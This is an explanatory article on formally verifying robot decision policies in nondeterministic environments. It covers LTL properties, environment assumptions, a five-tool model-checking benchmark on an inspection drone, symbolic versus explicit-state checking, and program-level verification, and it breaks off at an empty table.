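# Model checking and constraint-based planning for robot decisions in unpredictable environments

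## Robot decision policies and the claim that verifying them is impractical

Autonomous robots, such as driverless cars, pilotless aircraft and domestic assistants, act in the physical world and choose their actions without a person directing each one. Because these robots can injure people, their builders have to show that the choices are safe. Watching a robot for a while is weak evidence of safety because a test covers only the situations that happened to arise. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) argue that testing and simulation alone are insufficient for these robots, although they suffice for many other engineered systems. They turn instead to formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying what software must do and proving that it does it.

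Developers can apply formal methods to a robot's decisions in two ways. They can write the decision logic themselves and then check it, or they can specify what counts as safe behaviour and have software generate the logic. A research group at KU Leuven in Belgium has worked on both. In 2023, two of its members argued for generating the logic, partly on the grounds that the unpredictability of real environments often makes checking hand-written logic impractical.

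### The decision layer and the factory robot

*A framework for verifying autonomous robotic agents against environment assumptions*, by Dinh and Holvoet, describes the software of a typical robot as a chain. Perception algorithms turn raw sensor data into positions, distances and detected obstacles. A monitoring module converts these readings into a small set of discrete values, so that any battery charge under some threshold becomes "low". The decision layer uses these values to select one or several high-level actions, such as taking off or flying home for a drone. Each action starts motion planning and control algorithms, which compute the motor commands.

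The decision layer is easier to verify formally than perception or motion control because it has finitely many inputs and outputs. Perception algorithms are often black boxes, and motion control involves optimisation over continuous quantities. A proof about the decision layer therefore has to assume that the rest of the system works correctly. In *Verifying autonomous decision making against environment assumptions*, Dinh and Holvoet assume that the discrete inputs to their inspection drone's decision layer are always correct. If the battery is nearly empty but the monitoring module reports "ok", the robot will act as though it had enough charge, and checking the decision logic alone will not reveal the error.

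A robot small enough to follow by hand comes from Vermaelen and Holvoet (2023), in *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming*. It is a battery-powered vehicle that carries small workpieces around an automated demonstration factory. It has a camera, a laser scanner and a looping conveyor belt on top, with which it receives workpieces from one workstation and delivers them to another. People work on the same floor, with no barrier between them and the robot. Four variables describe its situation:

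| State variable | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Location | corridor, charger, workstation 1, workstation 2 |
| Battery | low, ok |
| Load | loaded, free |
| Conveyor | on, off |

This list of discrete variables is the robot's *state vector*. Each combination of values is one state, so there are 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 states. The robot has eight actions: moving to each of the four locations, receiving a workpiece, delivering one, stopping the conveyor, and charging. The corridor connects the other locations, so every trip between two workstations passes through it. The main hazard is a conveyor still running when the robot enters the corridor, because it could drop a workpiece or hurt someone there.

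A *decision policy* is a table or function that gives, for every state, the set of actions the robot executes. Dinh and Holvoet write it as a function π from S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₙ, the possible combinations of values of the n state variables, to sets of actions drawn from the robot's repertoire. The set may hold several actions or none at all. Vermaelen and Holvoet print four of the 32 entries for the factory robot:

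| Location | Battery | Load | Conveyor | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | ok | free | off | move to workstation 1 |
| corridor | low | free | off | move to charger |
| workstation 2 | ok | free | on | stop conveyor |
| corridor | low | free | on | stop conveyor |

The policy has no memory beyond the state vector. How the robot came to be in the corridor with a low battery does not affect what it does there, unless another variable records that history. A robot that behaves properly should never be in the state in the last row, but the table has to cover it because something outside the robot's control may put the robot there.

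### Several possible next states

Even with a complete policy, nobody can predict exactly what will happen to the robot. Suppose it is at workstation 1 and executes the action of receiving a workpiece. The intended result is a running conveyor with a workpiece on it. But an oddly shaped workpiece may get stuck, which leaves the conveyor running and the robot empty, or a heavy one may block the belt, which leaves the conveyor off and the robot empty. One action in one state can therefore lead to three different next states. Events beyond the robot's control also make the next state uncertain. For example, the battery value may change from "ok" to "low" in the middle of any trip.

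A model is *nondeterministic* when it allows several possible next states and attaches no probabilities to them. A probabilistic model would include those probabilities, for instance a 97% chance that loading succeeds. Vermaelen and Holvoet leave them out because unintended outcomes occur too sporadically for anyone to estimate their frequency accurately. They concede in a footnote that a developer who has accurate probabilities would do better with a Markov decision process, the standard model for planning with known odds. A nondeterministic model treats rare and common outcomes alike, so a proof of safety must hold whichever outcome occurs, and the model cannot express that an accident is possible but very unlikely.

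### What it means for a policy to be correct

The robot's behaviour over time is an endless sequence of states, and a requirement is a statement about such sequences. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the usual language for these statements. In *LTL Semantics for Tumato*, Vermaelen and Holvoet (2025) use it to define what robot specifications mean. Three LTL operators are enough for most purposes.

*Always*, written G, means that a condition holds in every state of the sequence. For the factory robot:

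G((Location = corridor or Location = charger) → Conveyor = off)

In words, the conveyor is never on while the robot is in the corridor or at the charger.

*Next*, written X, means that a condition holds in the state that immediately follows. If the conveyor is somehow running in the corridor, it should be off one step later:

G((Location = corridor and Conveyor = on) → X(Conveyor = off))

This formula matters only after an outside disturbance, because the situation that triggers it never arises while the first formula holds. What counts as the "next" state is also a modelling decision. A trip across the factory takes far longer than switching off a belt, yet a model may count each as one step. Vermaelen and Holvoet acknowledge that treating an action's effect as holding in the next state is an idealisation.

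*Eventually*, written F, means that a condition holds at some later point, without a deadline. An empty robot should at some point obtain a workpiece:

G(Load = free → F(Load = loaded))

The formulas for the conveyor are *safety* properties, which require that something bad never happens or that it ends at once. The formula for the workpiece is a *liveness* property, which requires that something good eventually happens. A specification needs both kinds, because a robot that stands still forever with its conveyor off is safe but delivers nothing. A finite sequence of behaviour that ends with the conveyor running in the corridor refutes the safety property, whereas refuting the liveness property takes an endless sequence in which the workpiece never arrives, for example because a pallet permanently blocks workstation 1. No policy can prevent such a blockage, so liveness properties usually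 hold only under some restriction on how the world behaves.

### Checking a policy and generating one

*Verification* checks whether an existing policy meets the specification. *Model checking* does this automatically. The developer supplies a model of the system and a property, and the model checker explores every execution the model allows. It either confirms that the property holds in all of them or returns a counterexample, an execution in which the property fails.

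Suppose someone changed the third row of the policy above so that the robot left workstation 2 for the corridor without stopping the conveyor. A model checker would find a short execution in which the robot delivers its workpiece and then enters the corridor with the belt still running. Developers value such counterexamples because they show how a failure comes about. The policy is not always at fault, however. *Formal Verification of an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) lists two other possible causes: the specification may not express what its writer intended, or the model may misdescribe the design.

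*Synthesis* starts from the specification and produces a policy that meets it. Tumato, the KU Leuven planner, does this with a constraint solver. A developer declares the states, actions, safety rules and goals, and the solver searches for suitable actions in each state. If it finds none for a state, the planner reports that state to the developer. Vermaelen and Holvoet accept that a model checker could in principle verify the resulting policies, but consider this unnecessary because the solver enforces the rules as it builds the policy.

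Verification and synthesis both need a description of what can happen after each action, and neither can account for an outcome that the description omits.

### The claim and three ways to read it

In one sentence of the abstract of their 2023 paper, Vermaelen and Holvoet write that model checking and other formal approaches can analyse decision logic, but that the nondeterminism of realistic environments makes these approaches "rather troublesome and often impractical". Vermaelen (2023) is slightly more cautious in a doctoral consortium paper, *Safe Behavior Specification and Planning for Autonomous Robotic Systems in Uncertain Environments*, and says only that nondeterminism *can* have this effect.

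Neither paper supports the sentence with a measurement. The experiments in the 2023 paper measure how long the authors' own planner takes on two models, but they don't include running a model checker on either. Vermaelen and Holvoet leave a comparison with more traditional approaches to future work. Their later study, *An empirical evaluation of a formal approach versus ad hoc implementations* (2025), compares Tumato with programs that participants had written ad hoc. The 2023 paper also does not cite the drone benchmark by Dinh and Holvoet, in which they had already timed five model checkers on a much larger policy. This omission is odd because Holvoet is an author of both papers.

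None of this makes the claim false. Abstracts often motivate a new method by criticizing the old one, and the criticism may well be right. But "impractical" can mean at least three things here, and each calls for different evidence. For example, a model checker that finished in a second would solve the problem of computing time but not the problem of bad models.

Read most literally, the claim means that checking takes too much computation. Nondeterminism adds to the work because the model checker must follow every possible outcome. If the environment may change the factory robot's variables in any way, each of the 32 states can be followed by any of the 32, which makes 1,024 possible transitions. Adding one two-valued variable, such as whether a person is nearby, raises this to 64 states and 4,096 transitions. This growth is called *state explosion*. Dinh and Holvoet note that many authors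 regard computational complexity as a common limitation of model checking, and their own drone policy has 221,184 states. Vermaelen also calls computational complexity the main drawback of LTL approaches, but he means generating behaviour from LTL, not checking it.

Verification may also be impractical because nobody can write down a faithful model of the environment. Dinh and Holvoet consider a formal, high-fidelity model "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve. Researchers often use a grid or a graph instead, but a proof about the grid may not hold on the factory floor. Modeling is harder still when the system includes people. According to *Verification of a Search-and-Rescue Drone With Humans in the Loop* (2023), formal verification then requires a model of how those people are expected to interact with the system, and someone has to gather the data for that model. Models can also omit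 ordinary events. In the published specification of the factory robot, a trip to workstation 1 may fail and leave the robot in the corridor, but a trip to workstation 2 always succeeds, so the model doesn't cover the case where workstation 2 is blocked.

Finally, the verdict may depend on assumptions that fail. Dinh and Holvoet do not try to build a full model of the environment. They write down restrictions on its behaviour, called *environment assumptions*, and have the model checker verify a conditional formula:

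assumptions → property

Dinh and Holvoet's drone must notify its operator when, for instance, the battery is low. It cannot do so without a communication link, so they list the assumption that the link is never lost. If the link does fail, the proof remains valid but guarantees nothing about the notification. Similarly, the proof that an empty factory robot eventually obtains a workpiece assumes that workstation 1 does not stay blocked forever. Dinh and Holvoet see an advantage in writing such assumptions out, because a low-fidelity model contains many unstated ones. On this reading, the check may be quick and its result correct, but the environment may still violate the assumptions.

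## Model checking a decision policy against an unpredictable environment

Computing time is the easiest of these obstacles to measure, and Dinh and Holvoet measured it in 2020. They wrote the complete decision policy of a pylon-inspection drone in the input languages of five model checkers and timed each tool on the same properties. The policy came from the industrial project SafeDroneWare and had already run on a real drone, a DJI Matrice 100. To interpret the timings, readers need to know how Dinh and Holvoet represented the unpredictable environment.

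### The inspection drone

Before each flight, the drone waits for its operator's permission and loads a configuration with the pylon's location and a flight pattern. The operator can take manual control at any time, or abort the mission and let the drone fly home by itself. If something blocks the drone's path for long, the drone must notify the operator and propose alternatives, such as a different path. If the obstacle detector stops sending information for, say, half a second, the drone treats it as failed and hovers until new information arrives. The communication link can be stable, degraded (carrying only critical information) or lost.

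Sixteen state variables record all this, with 221,184 (2¹³ × 3³) combinations of values, so thirteen of the variables must have two values and three must have three. For each combination, the policy selects a set from 17 possible actions, which include taking off, going to the landing zone and notifying the operator of a critical battery.

The requirements call for four properties:

- *Landing zone*: the drone always lands at one of the predefined landing zones.
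- *Permission*: it never flies without permission.
- *Notification*: it always notifies the operator when the battery is low, the path is blocked, the link is degraded or the obstacle detector has failed.
- *Completion*: in normal circumstances, it eventually completes the inspection.

### From a table to formulas

A table with more than 200,000 rows makes a very large input file, and a model checker would need a lot of memory and time to process it. Dinh and Holvoet therefore compress the policy first. They illustrate the method on a small take-off and landing policy with three variables and eight rows:

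| Battery | Flight | Destination | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| above | landed | not reached | take off |
| above | landed | reached | none |
| above | flying | not reached | navigate to point |
| above | flying | reached | land |
| below | landed | not reached | none |
| below | landed | reached | none |
| below | flying | not reached | land |
| below | flying | reached | land |

"Above" and "below" refer to a battery threshold. For each action, one can ask in which rows the policy selects it, and write the answer as a logical formula. Dinh and Holvoet use *disjunctive normal form*, in which a formula is a series of alternatives joined by "or", and each alternative is a series of conditions joined by "and". An algorithm called Espresso searches for short formulas of this kind. For the small policy, it produces three:

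- take off: Flight = landed and Destination = not reached and Battery = above
- navigate to point: Flight = flying and Destination = not reached and Battery = above
- land: (Flight = flying and Destination = reached) or (Flight = flying and Battery = below)

The two alternatives for landing cover three rows of the table, and the rows without actions need no formula. The formulas select the same actions as the table in all eight states. How much a larger policy shrinks depends on its regularity. A table filled in at random would hardly compress, but a policy that lands the drone whenever the battery is low, regardless of the other variables, has a short formula for landing.

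### An environment that can do anything

Dinh and Holvoet then model the drone's surroundings, starting with no restrictions. An execution is a sequence of steps, each representing one decision cycle. In every cycle, each state variable can take any value from its domain, and the formulas then determine the actions. The drone may therefore be on the ground in one step and in the air in the next without having taken off, and a destination it has reached may become unreached again.

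Such a model is easy to write in NuSMV, one of the five tools. A NuSMV user normally gives a rule for each variable's next value. A variable without such a rule is unconstrained and can change nondeterministically (Roveri, 1999, *A Hands-on Tutorial on Model Checking*). Lecturers at the University of Edinburgh teach this as a way to model nondeterministic inputs. The entire environment for the small policy therefore consists of three variable declarations.

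This model is absurd as a description of flight, but it errs in a useful direction. It allows everything that could really happen to these variables, along with much that could not. Any property that holds in it therefore holds in reality too, provided that the state variables are correct. One example is that the drone never starts a take-off with a weak battery:

G(take off → Battery = above)

This follows from the formula for taking off, so it holds however the environment behaves. But it concerns only which action the policy selects, and most useful properties concern what happens afterwards. *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* similarly notes that developers can verify that a robot always tries to make the right decisions, but can never guarantee their external effects.

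### Turning counterexamples into assumptions

Dinh and Holvoet first verify each property without any assumption. If the model checker returns a counterexample, they look for the unrealistic behaviour that causes it, exclude that behaviour with an environment assumption, and run the check again. They repeat this until the property holds.

The small policy is simple enough to go through this loop by hand. Suppose the developer wants a drone with a weak battery to come down eventually:

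G((Flight = flying and Battery = below) → F(Flight = landed))

The first check fails. In the counterexample, the drone is flying with a weak battery and an unreached destination, and it stays in that state forever. The policy selects the landing action at every step, as it should, but the free variable Flight keeps the value "flying". Nothing in the model connects the landing action with being on the ground. Dinh and Holvoet treat the effects of actions as assumptions about the environment as well, and one assumption from their list fits here. If the drone keeps executing the landing action, it will eventually have landed:

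G(G(land) → F(Flight = landed))

The developer now asks the model checker to verify that this assumption implies the property. The check fails again, with a different counterexample:

| Step | Flight | Destination | Battery | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flying | not reached | below | land |
| 2 | flying | not reached | above | navigate to point |
| 3 | flying | not reached | below | land |

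Step 3 is the same state as step 1, so the execution can repeat forever. The drone starts to land, the battery value recovers, the drone resumes its flight, and the battery value drops again. This does not violate the assumption, because the drone never *keeps* executing the landing action.

The second counterexample is more worrying than the first because a real drone could behave this way. A battery reading close to the threshold may well fluctuate. In their companion paper on the same drone, Dinh and Holvoet specify a monitor that sets the battery variable to "ok", "low" or "critical" depending on the range of the current charge. That monitor would not prevent a fluctuating reading from switching the value back and forth.

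The developer can respond by changing the software, so that a low value persists until the drone is on the ground. Or the developer can assume that the problem does not arise:

G((Flight = flying and Battery = below) → X(Battery = below))

The property holds with either remedy. Suppose the drone is flying with a weak battery and never lands. Then the battery value stays "below", and the policy selects the landing action at every step. By the landing assumption, the drone eventually lands, which is a contradiction.

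A person has to decide how to respond to the counterexamples the model checker finds. A careless developer could have added the assumption G(Battery = above), which says that the battery never gets weak. The property would then have held at once, but the proof would have been worthless. Used carefully, the loop improves the design as well as the proof. Dinh and Holvoet report that the counterexamples revealed possible failures they had not thought of when designing the drone.

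### What the drone's proofs assume

Dinh and Holvoet give ten example assumptions for the full policy. Some describe the starting position and the physics: the drone begins on the ground at a landing zone, changes location only while flying, and switches between flying and landed only by executing the corresponding action. Others concern the operator, who eventually gives permission to start and never withdraws it. The rest concern equipment. For instance, the communication link is never lost, and after some point the obstacle detector never fails.

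Several of these assumptions exclude serious accidents. A drone that falls out of the sky stops flying without executing the landing action, so it violates the assumption about changing between flying and landed. In the companion paper, Dinh and Holvoet write a similar restriction as a formula:

G((next altitude = 0 and altitude > 0) → land)

The proof that the drone always lands at the right place therefore does not cover crashes. This is a reasonable limit for a proof about decision logic, since no high-level action can keep a drone with a broken rotor in the air. But someone who reads only the property, "the drone must always land at one of the predefined landing zones", could easily think it rules out a crash onto a road.

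The wording of an assumption can also affect whether a real drone satisfies it. In the benchmark, a drone that keeps executing the take-off action eventually flies, which allows for some delay. The companion paper contains a stronger version, in which the altitude increases in the next step whenever the drone executes this action. Dinh and Holvoet mention 100 milliseconds as a possible interval between updates of the state vector. If a step in the model were that short, motors that need a second to reach speed would violate the stronger assumption.

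Assumptions about the distant future are idealised in another way. The assumption that an obstacle detector works forever from some moment on is never true of a real detector. It replaces the weaker assumption that the detector will work long enough for the robot to finish the inspection, which is harder to express in LTL.

The assumptions can also be so strong that no execution satisfies them all. The formula "assumptions → property" is then true for any property, so proving it does not show that the policy is correct. The NuSMV manual contains a related warning that some specifications can become "vacuously true" in models that deadlock.

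One formula in the companion paper appears to have this defect. To prove that the drone eventually visits all three inspection points, Dinh and Holvoet assume that eventually nothing blocks it. As printed, the formula requires that from some moment on, at every step, the drone is heading for a point, it has visited fewer than three points, and its distance to the current point decreases. A drone that satisfies this can never complete the inspection, because completing it means visiting all three points. And if the distances are whole numbers within fixed bounds, no drone can satisfy it, because such a distance cannot decrease forever. Their description in words doesn't have this problem, so they probably meant a conditional: *whenever* the drone is heading for an unvisited point, the distance decreases. A developer can catch such errors by having the model checker verify "assumptions → false".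 If this formula holds, the assumptions contradict each other or the model.

### State explosion in numbers

As with the factory robot, a model with *n* states has *n*² transitions if every variable is free. Dinh and Holvoet also prepared a simplified version of the full policy, with six variables and six actions, to confirm that they had modelled the problem correctly in each tool.

| Policy | Variables | States | Transitions if all variables are free |
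|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off and landing example | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| Simplified drone | 6 | 64 | 4,096 |
| Full drone | 16 | 221,184 | about 4.9 × 10¹⁰ |

Ten additional variables multiply the number of states by 3,456 and the number of transitions by almost 12 million.

Small changes to the variables themselves also make the model much larger. Dinh and Holvoet suggest that a policy can account for uncertainty through an extra value, "unknown", for when a drone cannot tell whether it is flying. Adding this value to all sixteen variables would produce about 102 million states (3¹³ × 4³) and roughly 10¹⁶ transitions.

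Environment assumptions remove many of these transitions. A tool that lists transitions one by one still has to work out which ones remain.

### Enumerating states

Explicit-state model checkers examine states individually. They start from the initial states, compute every possible next state, store the new ones, and continue from those until no new states appear. ProB, SPIN and TLC work this way in the benchmark.

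A free variable takes a lot of computation for such a tool to handle because each of its values leads to a separate next state. In ProB, the user has to set a maximum number of initial states and a maximum number of outcomes per operation. To check the drone policy completely, the user has to set both to 221,184, the number of possible state vectors.

In the model without assumptions, each of the drone's states has 221,184 possible successors. To go through all 4.9 × 10¹⁰ transitions in 20 minutes, a tool would have to process about 41 million per second. The number of states alone does not explain the difficulty. *Symbolic Model Checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1992) put the limit of the explicit-state methods of its time at about 10⁸ reachable states, several hundred times more than the drone has. Explicit-state checking works much better on communication protocols, where only a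 few things can happen next. Nondeterminism is therefore a real problem for these tools, as Vermaelen and Holvoet's claim suggests.

### Representing sets of states as formulas

Symbolic model checkers represent a set of states as one formula instead of listing each state, and the size of the formula need not depend on the size of the set. The formula "the drone is flying and the battery is below the threshold" describes two of the eight states in the small policy. In a model with thirteen more two-valued variables, the same formula would describe 16,384 states.

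NuSMV stores such formulas as *binary decision diagrams* (BDDs). A BDD is a chart of yes-or-no tests that ends in "true" or "false", and identical parts of the chart appear only once. The small policy's condition for landing needs three tests. The first checks whether the drone is flying. If not, the result is "false". The second checks whether it has reached its destination. If so, the result is "true". Otherwise, the result depends on the third test, which checks the battery.

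To find the reachable states, the tool starts with the formula for the initial states and computes the formula for every state that can come next. It adds the new states to the old and repeats the calculation until the formula stops changing. If the small drone starts on the ground and its other variables can take any value, the initial formula is "Flight = landed", which covers four states. After one step every state is possible, so the formula becomes "true". A further step changes nothing, so the calculation ends, and it would end just as quickly with 221,184 states.

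In a symbolic check, an unpredictable environment has the opposite effect from the one it has in enumeration. A variable that may take any value places no condition on the next state, so it adds nothing to the formula that describes the transitions. Restrictions make this formula longer, so the computation a symbolic check needs depends more on the policy, the property and the assumptions than on the number of things that can happen.

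Burch and colleagues verified models with more than 10²⁰ states by this method, and attributed its success to regularity that a simple table of states cannot exploit. They also warned that BDDs do not prevent state explosion in all cases. The size of a BDD depends heavily on the order in which it tests the variables. Their example, the formula (a and b) or (c and d), needs four tests in the order a, b, c, d but six in the order a, c, b, d. With ten such pairs, the BDD needs 20 tests if it tests the two members of each pair together, but 2,046 if it tests the first member of every pair before any second member.

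Another advantage of NuSMV in the drone benchmark was that Dinh and Holvoet could define the 17 actions as abbreviations, which the tool replaces with the corresponding formulas. The other models represented each action separately. The abbreviations leave fewer variables in the model but make the properties longer.

### Searching up to a fixed length

Bounded model checking searches only for counterexamples with at most *k* steps. The tool makes *k* copies of the state variables, one for each step, and writes a formula that is satisfiable only if some execution of that length violates the property. It then passes the formula to a SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false values that make the formula true. Alloy works this way, and Dinh and Holvoet set *k* to 50.

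Refuting a liveness property requires an endless execution, not just fifty steps, so Dinh and Holvoet require the last step to be identical to an earlier one, which closes the finite sequence into a loop. The fluctuating battery in the worked example produces such a loop. The loop needs three steps, so a search with *k* = 3 finds it but a search with *k* = 2 does not. A developer who stopped at *k* = 2 would wrongly believe that the landing assumption was sufficient.

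When Alloy finds no counterexample, it therefore shows only that none exists within the bound. This limit did not matter for the drone, because NuSMV verified the same four properties without such a bound.

The distinction matters again when the inputs are real numbers. In their companion paper, Dinh and Holvoet include the monitors in the verification, so the model contains quantities such as altitude and distance. They use nuXmv, a related model checker that also handles infinite systems. For real numbers, nuXmv relies on methods derived from bounded checking and may miss counterexamples. Using whole numbers within fixed bounds can make the check complete, but the model is coarser. Dinh and Holvoet tried both versions, and nuXmv verified all properties or returned counterexamples "within a few seconds".

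### Five model checkers on one drone

The benchmark ran on a desktop computer with a 4.2 GHz Intel Core i7-7700K processor and 32 GB of memory. Dinh and Holvoet allowed each tool 20 minutes per property. The table lists the time in seconds to verify each property with all necessary assumptions in place. A dash means that the tool reached no verdict.

| Policy | Property | ProB | SPIN | TLC | Alloy | NuSMV |
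|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified, 64 states | Landing zone | 1.686 | – | 1.121 | 0.419 | 0.009 |
| Simplified, 64 states | Notification | 1.618 | 0.505 | 1.108 | 0.372 | 0.010 |
| Simplified, 64 states | Completion | 31.260 | – | 1.367 | 0.554 | 0.012 |
| Full, 221,184 states | Landing zone | – | – | – | 1.028 | 0.582 |
| Full, 221,184 states | Permission | – | – | – | 1.332 | 0.016 |
| Full, 221,184 states | Notification | – | – | – | 1.968 | 0.016 |
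| Full, 221,184 states | Completion | – | – | – | 4.013 | 0.575 |

The simplified policy lacks the variables for the permission property, so Dinh and Holvoet did not test it there.

The three explicit-state tools verified none of the properties on the full policy. They did little better at finding errors, which is usually easier because one bad execution is enough. Without the assumptions, ProB and TLC found no counterexample to any property. SPIN found one for the landing-zone property after 2 minutes and 43 seconds, but it could not always find one for the others. NuSMV and Alloy found counterexamples quickly. With the assumptions, NuSMV took about 1.2 seconds to check all four properties together, and Alloy took about 8.3 seconds.

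Dinh and Holvoet write that the size of the policy had little effect on the computation time of NuSMV and Alloy. This is true of NuSMV on the notification property, where the time rose from 0.010 to 0.016 seconds. On the landing-zone property, the time became 65 times longer, which is still far less than the 3,456-fold increase in states. Two policy sizes are not enough to predict the computation time with 25 or 40 variables.

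The length of the formulas may have caused SPIN's failures on the simplified policy. The number of states cannot be the reason, because any model checker should be able to handle a model with 64 states and at most 4,096 transitions. SPIN and ProB received the assumptions as part of the property, in the form "assumptions → property". An explicit-state tool has to translate such a formula into an automaton and explore it together with the model, and the automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. TLC cannot check formulas of this form, so Dinh and Holvoet built the assumptions into its model instead. TLC then verified the completion property in 1.4 seconds, while ProB needed 31 seconds and SPIN did not finish. These results fit the explanation, but Dinh and Holvoet did not test it. If it is right, some of the difficulty came from how they stated the assumptions, and a different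 encoding might have helped SPIN.

The tools also differed in how hard they were to use. Because of TLC's restriction, the modeller had to know where in the specification each assumption belonged. SPIN gives every variable a default starting value, so Dinh and Holvoet had to add an initialisation step and make their formulas ignore the state before it. Alloy has no built-in representation of time, so they had to translate every temporal statement into conditions on an ordered list of steps. They found the NuSMV model simplest to write, and it was also fastest to check.

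Dinh and Holvoet claim only that their results are representative of what someone would get after a reasonable effort to learn each language, not that their models are the best possible. They also warn that one case study "cannot blindly be generalized". The timings are from 2020, and later versions of the tools may perform differently. The timings also exclude the researchers' own work of studying counterexamples and formulating assumptions, which may well have taken longer than the model checking.

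### The claim after the benchmark

If the claim that nondeterminism makes model checking "often impractical" is about computing time, it does not hold for this drone. Before the assumptions restricted it, the drone's environment was as nondeterministic as a model with these variables can be, and NuSMV checked each property in less than a second. The claim does hold for explicit-state tools, which Dinh and Holvoet call unsuitable for verifying decision policies. But they also write that symbolic and bounded checking "show great potential", a distinction that Vermaelen and Holvoet do not make in 2023.

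Dinh and Holvoet describe a similar, earlier case in which researchers first used SPIN to verify the decisions of a domestic care robot. In a follow-up study, some of the same researchers switched to NuSMV and wrote its specification carefully by hand, which let them include more detail and verify more properties in less time. A team that tried only SPIN might reasonably have concluded that model checking was impractical for its robot.

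However, the benchmark covers a single drone whose policy compressed well, so it does not show that symbolic checking will work for every robot. Several robots acting together, or a policy without much regularity, could produce formulas that are too large. Developers may then have to simplify the model or check the robot's decision program in another way, and both options have drawbacks.

Modelling the environment is still difficult, but less so. Dinh and Holvoet needed only a list of restrictions, and they used counterexamples to find where the list was incomplete. But someone still has to judge whether each restriction is true of the real world and express it correctly. They acknowledge that encoding the assumptions takes expert knowledge of LTL, and the formula about blocked paths suggests that even experts make mistakes. Nobody has measured how many hours this work took for the drone,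 but if verification was impractical here, the work of encoding assumptions is the more likely reason.

Faster tools do not help when an assumption fails during a flight. *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* recommends checking at runtime whether a system stays within the restrictions its verification depends on. This works for an assumption such as "the communication link is never lost", because software can detect the loss and raise an alarm. But no runtime check can show that "the operator eventually gives permission" is false, because the permission may still come however long the drone has waited.

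A generated policy still needs such assumptions. Vermaelen and Holvoet consider an action that has no effect, such as a robot's failed attempt to move to the next cell of a grid. The policy then selects the same action again, "presumably leading to a new state eventually". They call this an implicit assumption that the developer must take into account. Dinh and Holvoet needed nearly the same assumption for their drone's take-off and landing, and wrote it as a formula.

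## Ways to make verification manageable and what each gives up

NuSMV could check the inspection drone's policy within seconds because the policy was a finite table that compressed into short formulas. Other robots keep their decision logic in a program, work in groups, or depend on quantities with many possible values. Their developers usually have to simplify something before a model checker can finish, and this affects what the result proves.

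### Allowing too much or too little

A model *over-approximates* the world if it allows everything that can really happen and also some things that cannot. The drone's environment without assumptions was an extreme case. A proof in such a model also holds in reality, but the model checker may raise false alarms, which are counterexamples that could never occur. Restricting the model removes alarms, but the proof then covers only the behaviour that remains.

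It isn't always clear whether an alarm is false. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) checked a cruise-control program against every combination of its inputs, including reports that the driver was braking and accelerating at the same time. A driver is unlikely to do this, but a faulty sensor could report it, so they consider it debatable whether the model allows too much. Excluding the combination would leave a developer less to check, but the results would not cover a car with that fault.

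Over-approximation is safe only for proving that a property holds in *every* execution. If a developer wants to show that *some* execution completes a delivery, the over-approximate model may contain a successful delivery that the real robot could never make.

### Checking the program itself

Dennis and colleagues check the code that makes the decisions, so they do not need a separate model of it. Their programs are *agents*, with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A plan specifies what the agent does when it has a certain goal and certain beliefs. The model checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), runs the program on a modified Java virtual machine that can return to an earlier point and continue differently.

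Dennis and colleagues replace the environment with random perceptions. Each time the agent acts, the test environment draws a new set of perceptions, and AJPF returns to this point until it has tried every possible set. They only need to know which perceptions are possible, not how the world produces them. For robots with sensors, they get this from the code that converts sensor data into beliefs.

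The resulting proofs concern the agent's beliefs and choices. Dennis and colleagues prove that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening, rather than that nothing bad ever happens. In one example, a robot searches a 3 × 3 grid for a person buried in rubble. AJPF verified that if the robot never believes it sees the person, it eventually believes it has visited all nine squares.

To prove that the robot eventually finds the person, Dennis and colleagues had to add three assumptions: the robot believes it sees the person exactly when both are in the same square, its beliefs about its own location are correct, and the person stays still. An automatic theorem prover then derived the result. If the person crawls into a square the robot has already searched, the theorem no longer applies.

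Their run times come mainly from a program for satellites that fly in formation. Its developers had not written it with verification in mind. They had tested it on a physical test rig and in simulation, where a "gremlin" agent caused hardware failures, but AJPF still revealed situations that the program could not handle. For example, a satellite might detect a newly broken thruster after it had aborted its manoeuvre. The developers added plans for these cases.

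The table shows three of the checks on a single satellite. The third column assumes that each perception can be present or absent independently of the others.

| Failures allowed | Perceptions that vary | Input combinations | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 33 | 10 s |
| Thruster x | 4 | 16 | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| Thrusters x, y and z | 8 | 256 | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

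Each additional yes-or-no perception doubles the number of combinations that AJPF must try. But the rows do not isolate this effect, because Dennis and colleagues checked a different property in each. The property in the middle row contains four assumptions, which also enlarge the search. When the researchers tried to extend these assumptions to all three thrusters, the search automaton became too large to build in a reasonable time.

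AJPF also takes a long time per state, between 0.15 and 0.3 seconds in these checks, partly because it has to execute the program to find out what comes next. Yang and Holvoet (2024), in *Model Checking of vGOAL*, cite an earlier comparison in which AJPF took 9 hours to verify a property that SPIN verified in 65 seconds.

Dennis and colleagues limit the search by assuming that the agent reasons instantly and that its perceptions change only when it acts. Their proof therefore does not cover cases where a thruster fails while the agent is deciding what to do.

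### Translating the program into a model

Switching to a faster model checker requires a model in that checker's input language, which someone can write by hand. The researchers who moved from SPIN to NuSMV wrote theirs this way for their domestic care robot, a Care-O-bot whose environment Luckcuck and colleagues list as a "Robot House". They changed both the tool and the way they wrote the model, so NuSMV may not account for all of the speedup.

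A proof about a hand-written model applies to the robot only if the model matches the robot's program. If the modeller misreads a rule, the model checker may verify behaviour that the robot does not have. The modeller also has to update the model whenever the program changes. AJPF avoids both problems because it runs the program itself.

Holvoet's group at KU Leuven has automated the translation. *Generating Safe Autonomous Decision-Making in ROS* (2022) describes a translator that turns a program in the agent language GOAL into a *transition system*, a list of states and the possible steps between them. A model checker then checks the safety properties on that list. Yang and Holvoet do the same for vGOAL, the group's extension of GOAL, and prove that the generated model behaves exactly as the vGOAL specification does.

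The method was tested on three mobile robots that carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to a drop-off station. The robots compete for locations, and any action can fail. Each delivery is one goal.

| Deliveries per robot | States | Generating the model | Checking it with NuSMV |
|---|---|---|---|
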